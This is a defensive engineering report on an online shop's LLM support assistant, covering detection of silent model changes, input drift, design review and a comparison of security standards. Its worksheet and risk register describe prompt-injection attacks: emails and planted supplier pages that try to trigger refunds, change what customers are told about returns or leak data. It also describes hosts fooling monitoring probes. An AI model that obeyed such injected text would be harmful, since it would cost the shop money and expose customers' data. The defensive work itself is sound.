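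A dishonest host could recognise the letter "x" and answer it from a stored copy. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a subtler version, in which the host adjusts a new configuration until it matches the old one on the expected probes. Extra queries of the same kind won't expose this, but changing the probes regularly and making them look like ordinary emails would make the deception harder. Attestation is more reliable: secure hardware signs each reply together with a record of the configuration that produced it. But hosts would have to cooperate, and the infrastructure to do this at commercial scale doesn't exist yet. Accidents and routine updates seem a bigger worry than deception for a shop that buys directly from a large host, though deception is a reasonable worry with an unknown reseller offering a large discount.

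### Eighty-eight false alarms a year

A test that runs every hour runs 8,760 times a year. If it has a 1% threshold and the model never changes, the expected number of alarms is:

8,760 × 0.01 = 87.6

That is one or two false alarms a week. The two field trials found about 0.9 and 2.4 suspected changes per endpoint a year, so nearly every alarm would be false. If each took half an hour to investigate, the team would spend 44 hours a year on them or, more likely, stop investigating. Monitoring the fallback model and the filter as well would triple the number of false alarms.

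If each test uses the latest 24 hourly responses, successive tests share 23 of them. False alarms still average 88 a year, but they come in clusters, and a cluster looks a lot like a real change.

A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would also miss more of the small changes. To get one false alarm a year, the shop would need a threshold of about 0.011%. The permutation test would then need tens of thousands of random splits instead of 1,000, which still takes little compute.

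Testing once a day reduces the expected number of false alarms to 3.65 a year, but delays the warning of a real change. The shop can also repeat the test with new responses after each alarm and ignore the alarm unless the second test also raises one. If the two tests were independent, a false alarm would get through about once in 27 years (365 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0365 a year). They won't be fully independent, because an unusually busy afternoon at the host could affect both. But even at ten times that rate, the shop would have a false alarm only about once every three years.

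Requiring a second test to confirm a change can reduce sensitivity. A test that detects a certain change 90% of the time will detect it twice in a row 81% of the time. This reduction matters little when the change is permanent, because the test runs again the next morning, but it matters more for a fault that lasts only a few hours.

### When the customers change instead

Staff may start correcting more drafts even though the model hasn't changed. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) lists silent provider updates and input drift as separate types of failure. Bajaj also found that 53% of 36 publicly documented AI system failures were silent, meaning that no monitoring caught them. That percentage is only a rough guide, because the cases aren't a random sample and one category counts as silent by definition.

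A common measure of input drift is the population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check credit-scoring models. It compares the share of inputs in each category during two periods:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

For the shop, an ordinary week and the first week of January might compare like this:

| Type of email | Ordinary week | January | Contribution to PSI |
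|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 4% | 8% | 0.028 |
| Deliveries | 50% | 36% | 0.046 |
| Product questions | 30% | 32% | 0.001 |
| Other | 16% | 24% | 0.032 |

The total is about 0.11. By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. Refund emails have doubled, but they add less than 0.03 to the total because they are a small share of all emails. The shop should also track the refund share separately, because mistakes there cost money.

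To compare a quantity such as email length, teams often use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60% of old emails and 45% of new ones are under 100 words, the gap at that point is 15 percentage points. To compare meaning, the software can embed the emails and compare the two sets using the same kind of distance that Gao and colleagues use for replies. With 14,000 emails a week, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant, so the shop should base its alarm on the size of the shift, not the p-value.

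None of these measures should depend on the hosted model. If that model sorts the emails and starts labeling more of them "other", the index will rise even if customers' emails haven't changed. A small embedding model on the shop's own machines avoids this, as long as nobody updates it. Alternatively, staff can sort 200 random emails by hand each month.

Input drift usually calls for new test cases and perhaps new help pages. Once the shop has a year of data, comparing January with the previous January will keep it from mistaking seasonal changes in input around Christmas for an incident.

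### A two-stage alarm for the support assistant

The detectors are cheap and sensitive but can't show whether a change matters. The regression suite can, for the behaviours it covers, but it is too slow and expensive to run every hour, so the shop can use a detector to decide when to run it.

Its choice of detector depends on what the host allows:

| What the host offers | Detector |
|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | Log-probability tracking |
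| A temperature setting and a visible first token | B3IT |
| Text only | Model Equality Testing once a day, for about $61 a year at GPT-4.1's prices |

Suppose the host returns log-probabilities and the software sends one short request an hour. At six every morning, the software compares the last 24 responses with 168 from the week when this version passed the suite. The baseline is fixed because a comparison with the day before could miss a slow change. If the p-value is below 1%, the software collects 24 more responses and repeats the test. If the second p-value is also below 1%, it runs the suite.

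Because the suite uses saved inputs, a failure points to the model. What happens next depends on which part fails:

| Result | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Everything passes | Developer on duty, next working day | Records the date of the change and starts a new detector baseline |
| Refund reasons or planted attacks fail | Software immediately, then the developer on duty | The software stops using the model for refunds, and signed-in customers pick a reason from a menu. The developer tests the fallback model and switches to it |
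| Policy answers or safety questions fail | Head of support | Staff write those replies themselves until a working model is in place |
| Everything passes, but staff are still correcting more drafts | Head of support | Checks for input drift and recent edits to the help pages |

When everything passes, the shop should keep its original baseline and suite scores as well as the new ones. Otherwise five small changes, each acceptable by itself, could add up to a large one that no comparison reveals.

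The developer on duty needs permission to switch models at a weekend without asking anyone. Turning automatic refunds back on can wait for a working day and should happen only after the test suite passes. The developer should also send the host the times and request IDs of some bad replies. Anthropic says users' reports of specific changes helped it isolate its faults in 2025.

Besides running the suite when the detector flags a change, the shop should run it every week, after any incident notice from the host, and when staff correct unusually many drafts. If they normally correct 5%, that is 100 out of 2,000 a day, and chance alone will rarely push the number above 130. If a fault like Anthropic's affected 0.8% of emails, it would add at most 16 corrections a day, too few to pass that threshold. At 16% it would affect 320 emails, and if one in five of those needed correcting, the total would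 reach about 160 and trigger the suite. This check depends on staff reading the drafts properly, but it covers real emails on whichever servers handle them, while the detector tests only its own probes.

The timing of a model change matters most at weekends. If the host replaced the model at 3 a.m. on Saturday, only three or four of the 24 responses in that day's test would come from the new model, so the alarm might not sound until 6 a.m. on Sunday. During those 27 hours, the refund limits in the payment code would protect the shop.

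Before launch, the shop can create the ground truth that the field trials lacked by quietly pointing the test system at a different version of the model. It can then record whether the detector flags the change, whether the suite starts, and how long a message takes to reach the developer on duty. The team can repeat the test with only one request in a hundred going to the other version. The detector will probably miss this smaller change, and the results will show the team how large a change has to be to trigger the alarm.

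## Reviewing the answers before building starts

A design review happens before there is code to test, so much of the evidence a reviewer wants doesn't exist yet. The team can show some of it, such as the 100 past emails they worked through by hand. For the rest, the reviewer can ask the team to commit to a test before launch and to write down now which result would count as a failure.

The reviewer should be someone who didn't design the system and has the authority to delay it. The US bank regulator OCC (2026) includes "independent challenge" in its framework for examining how banks use AI. A small shop with no audit department could pay an outside developer for a day's review.

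### Answers that someone can check

| Question | Weak answer | Answer that someone can check |
|---|---|---|
| Can an email raise the refund limit? | The system prompt forbids it | The assistant's credential cannot write to the table that holds the limit |
| Can a supplier's page change what customers hear about returns? | We use only trusted sources | Policy questions search only the help pages, and a second member of staff approves every change to them |
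| Would we notice if the host changed the model? | We monitor quality closely | Software compares the model's responses with a saved baseline at six every morning and alerts the developer on duty |

The system prompt contains the developer's instructions to the model, so "the system prompt forbids it" describes only what the team hopes the model will do. To check the stronger answer, a developer can log in with the assistant's credential, try to change the limit and see whether the database refuses. This takes five minutes, and the result doesn't depend on how an attacker words an email. David C suggests assessing the worst case as if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools, and a sentence in the prompt wouldn't stop that attacker.

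Calling a source "trusted" is too vague because a supplier can be reliable about a kettle's capacity and wrong about the shop's returns policy. The team can add a page promising 90-day returns to the test system's supplier collection, ask about returns, and check the log for the passages the software retrieved. If any of them came from that page, the control has failed, even if the draft correctly says 30 days.

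The answer "We monitor quality closely" leaves out who does the monitoring, when and how. The team plans to swap the model secretly before launch, which will test an answer that includes those details. Microsoft similarly says that teams should discover misuse mainly through their own logs rather than users' reports.

An answer can pass its check and still be inadequate, so the reviewer should also ask what each control leaves uncovered. For example, the database might protect the refund limit while the payment code fails to apply it to partial refunds. A weak control can be good enough when little depends on it, so a prompt instruction is a reasonable way to keep replies polite.

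### A worksheet for the support assistant

The worksheet below puts the shop's main decisions on one page. Its last column lists the events that make an old answer unreliable. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, similarly requires a team to repeat its threat modelling to deal with any security risk that a new or changed setting creates.

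| Question | Decision | Evidence that it works | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can a stranger's email make the assistant do? | Choose among fixed programs and four refund reasons | Planted text in every source on the map fails to trigger any other action | A new tool or source |
| Where do we rely on the model and filter alone? | Only for small losses that we can reverse | Adaptive attacks on this version, with the number of attempts | A new model or filter version |
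| Whose data can a tool call reach? | The signed-in customer's own orders | Ana's token fails to open Ben's order | A new tool or kind of user |
| How much money can we lose in 24 hours? | 4,500 euros at most | The payment code rejects a refund over the limit, and two simultaneous ones that exceed it together | A new limit or payment method |
| How can data leave? | No links or images written by the model | A draft with a planted image sends no request to a test server | A new channel, such as chat |
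| What persists after a session? | A few fixed fields, for 90 days | A planted note cannot authorise a refund, and expires on time | A new field |
| Which documents may it use? | Only sources with a named owner | Staff find and remove a fake product page, and list the drafts that used it | A new supplier, or a supplier's site changing hands |
| What happens when sources disagree? | Help pages decide shop policy, and staff decide disputed safety questions | Planted contradictions lead to the right draft or to staff | A new subject or country |
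| Which model do we use, and what replaces it? | A pinned version and a tested fallback | Both pass the regression suite, and a simulated retirement causes no double refunds | A new version or a retirement notice |
| Who acts if the model changes unannounced? | The developer on duty, who may switch models | A secret swap on the test system reaches that person | A new host, or a change to the host's API |

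Some of these events involve no change to the code. Suppose the shop starts selling to cafés, where several employees share an account. Limiting access to "the signed-in customer's own orders" now lets every employee see what the owner bought. A café that breaks two kettles in a month will also exceed the limit of one automatic refund every 30 days. The sales team signed up the cafés, so the developers may not hear about them until complaints arrive. Each event therefore needs someone who will hear about it early and knows to tell the developers, such as the purchasing manager for a new supplier.

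### Recording and signing for the remaining risk

A worksheet that shows no remaining risk is probably wrong. ETSI's standard acknowledges that AI systems will still carry a higher level of risk after a team applies its controls. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats residual risk as an expected result of using a model whose output varies, not as an engineering failure.

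The usual place to record it is a risk register, a list of risks with an owner for each. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends feeding technical teams' registers into the overall picture of risk that senior leaders use. In a small shop, this may just mean that the director reads the list. One entry could be:

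- Risk: an email gets the assistant to start a refund that nobody is owed.
- Expected loss: 216 euros a year, if 30 injected emails a month each ask for 60 euros and 1% succeed.
- Largest loss: 4,500 euros in 24 hours, if staff approve every false request.
- Warning sign: two successful injections in one month.
- Response: pause automatic refunds and check the log.
- Accepted by: the finance manager, until 30 June 2027.

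The shop can use the expected loss to decide whether the assistant is worth having, and the largest loss to judge whether the business could survive a very bad day. The expected loss is less reliable because it depends on the guess of 1%. The warning sign, two or more successes in the same month, is a test of that guess. At 30 attempts a month and a 1% success rate, such a month should come only about once every 27 months. If one comes in the first spring, the rate is probably higher than the finance manager agreed to.

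The person who signs should be responsible for the budget that pays for the loss and be able to turn the feature off. A developer under pressure to launch is a poor choice. The signature should lapse on its expiry date or when an event listed in the worksheet reopens the decision.

The shop can accept a risk to its own money more easily than a risk to its customers' data. If the assistant leaks customers' addresses, most of the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk, and a manager's signature doesn't remove the shop's legal duties to them. ETSI requires developers to tell a system's operator about threats they cannot resolve, and requires the operator to tell the users. The shop both builds and runs its assistant, so it has both duties. It should at least warn the staff who use the assistant, and arguably its customers too.

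### When the right answer is not to use a language model

Microsoft advises teams to rethink a feature they can't defend without unacceptable harm, instead of accepting the risk by default. David C makes the same point about whole applications, though in practice the decision is often about one function.

Suppose someone proposes letting the assistant change the email address on a customer's account when the customer writes to ask. A single successful attack would let a stranger take over the account, reset the password and read every past order. The shop could require the customer to sign in to confirm the change, but a signed-in customer can type the new address into an ordinary form, so using the model would add risk and save almost no work.

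The time needed for review can also be a reason not to use a model. The assistant saves work overall because skimming a draft is much quicker than writing a reply. But if staff have to check every claim in a reply about a possible injury, checking may take as long as writing it. In that case, the shop should send those emails straight to staff.

The assessment has to happen early enough that the team can still decide not to build the system. ETSI requires it as part of deciding whether to create an AI system, and it must cover the business need, the security risks and the planned mitigations. A team that has already announced a launch date will find it harder to conclude that a simpler tool, such as a web form, would be enough.

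### What official and industry documents require

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, first published its requirements as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and adopted them as a European standard, EN 304 223, that December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. Adoption doesn't by itself make the standard law, but a customer or regulator can now refer to it. In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation.

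NIST's guidance is less settled. Some of its titles also look unfamiliar, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Three documents are relevant, and none is final:

- Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, apply NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework to AI. Their preliminary draft came out in December 2025, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still gives its status as "Reviewing Comments".
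- NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* will adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular uses, including LLM assistants and agents. In May, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026), a NIST manager expected the draft on agents by early autumn. The project's page, last updated on 20 October, offers only an outline for predictive AI, which isn't what the shop is building.
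- A draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which NIST (2026) released on 9 November, classifies attacks on agents and the defences against them. It is open for comment until 18 December. NIST intends it as a common vocabulary for later standards, so it may help a team name its threats, but it isn't a list of design requirements.

Microsoft has extended its Security Development Lifecycle, the process its own engineers follow, to cover six AI topics: threat modelling, observability, memory, agents' identities and permissions, model release, and safe shutdown. When it announced the change, Microsoft promised practical guidance on each topic in the following months. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the US research organisation RAND, has tables of controls for each phase from design to operation. Its main design tables focus on access, encryption, testing and staff training.

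ETSI's most useful requirement on prompt injection is that, after a risk assessment, a system gets only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. A reviewer can apply this directly to the refund tool. But indirect prompt injection appears only in the standard's introduction. The examples in the clause on threat modelling are data poisoning and two attacks that extract information about a model's training data. These matter more to companies that train models than to a shop that rents one.

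RAND's design controls against prompt injection include penetration tests, staff training against social engineering, and a firewall that scans for attack signatures. Penetration tests can find real weaknesses, but training staff does little when the model reads an email before they do. An attacker can also keep rewording an attack to avoid the firewall's known signatures, which is the same weakness David C sees in blocking known phrases. RAND's tables include least privilege but apply it to the staff's access to data, and a hijacked model needs the same restriction.

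Retrieval gets less attention. ETSI defines data poisoning as putting malicious data into training datasets, so a false supplier page in a search index falls outside the definition. Its advice to record each document's address and collection date also covers only training data. ETSI requires systems to withstand attacks and unexpected inputs, which would in principle include such a page, but that doesn't help a team decide which sites to index. RAND's design controls call for integrity checks on training data and model code. Microsoft lists retrieved data among the ways unsafe input can enter, but none of its six topics covers choosing sources.

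ETSI covers model changes more fully, requiring teams to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use and to keep logs. However, it only recommends watching for sudden or gradual changes in behaviour and having developers give their customers versioned access to a model. RAND places anomaly detection in the deployment and operation phases. That makes sense for running a detector, but the team has to choose a host and plan its baseline well before then.

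A team could therefore meet ETSI's specific design clauses and apply all of RAND's main design controls, and still have nothing to write in the worksheet's rows on documents and unannounced model changes. For this shop, ETSI is the best starting point of the four because it is finished and its requirements are clear enough to audit, but the team still needs the worksheet to cover what ETSI leaves out.

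### Whether threat modelling prevents failures

The best field evidence comes from New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer systems. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018), in *The Battle for New York*, gave staff there an hour of training in threat modelling, followed by individual sessions. Thirty days later, 20 of the 25 participants were using it regularly at work without prompting. After 120 days, defences that the participants designed had blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented attackers from hijacking five privileged accounts and addressed three vulnerabilities in public-facing servers.

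These are real benefits for so little training. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of those problems the staff would have found anyway. The number of blocked attempts also overstates the number of breaches prevented, since many attempts would have failed regardless. The participants were defending existing systems, and language models weren't involved. Threat modelling looks worth an afternoon, but the shop can't use this result to estimate how many failures to expect with and without it.

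Controlled evidence is scarcer. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) proposed an experiment on whether a diagram, advice written by a language model, or both help practitioners judge which threats are real. By then the researchers had run only a pilot with 41 master's students to improve the experiment's design. For AI systems, the drop in attack success that Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz reported came from a single chatbot in a sandbox.

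The case for checklists rests mostly on judgement. RAND ranks its controls by how much risk each could reduce, using a weighted sum of the threats it addresses. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it doesn't measure how many incidents the controls prevented. Some of the threat names, such as model theft and insecure plugin design, come from an old edition of the OWASP list and are no longer in it.

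A common objection to checklists is that a team under pressure can fill in every row and then build what it had already planned. Microsoft largely accepts this, and says security policy falls short when people check it off mechanically. It recommends requirements that show engineers what a good solution looks like, explain how it reduces risk, and offer patterns that teams can adapt. It also recommends that security staff write the requirements with engineers, test them on real work and revise them often.

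The reply is sensible, but Microsoft gives no evidence that teams working this way have fewer failures. A team can also more easily claim to have met a requirement that it was free to interpret. A small shop doesn't have a security department to write requirements with its developers, so it probably needs a fixed list, with tests that make false answers harder to give.

The reviewer can still look for signs of box-ticking, such as a review that changed nothing in the design or an evidence column that cites documents ("see the security policy") instead of test results. Once a test system exists, the reviewer can pick two rows without warning and watch the team run those tests.
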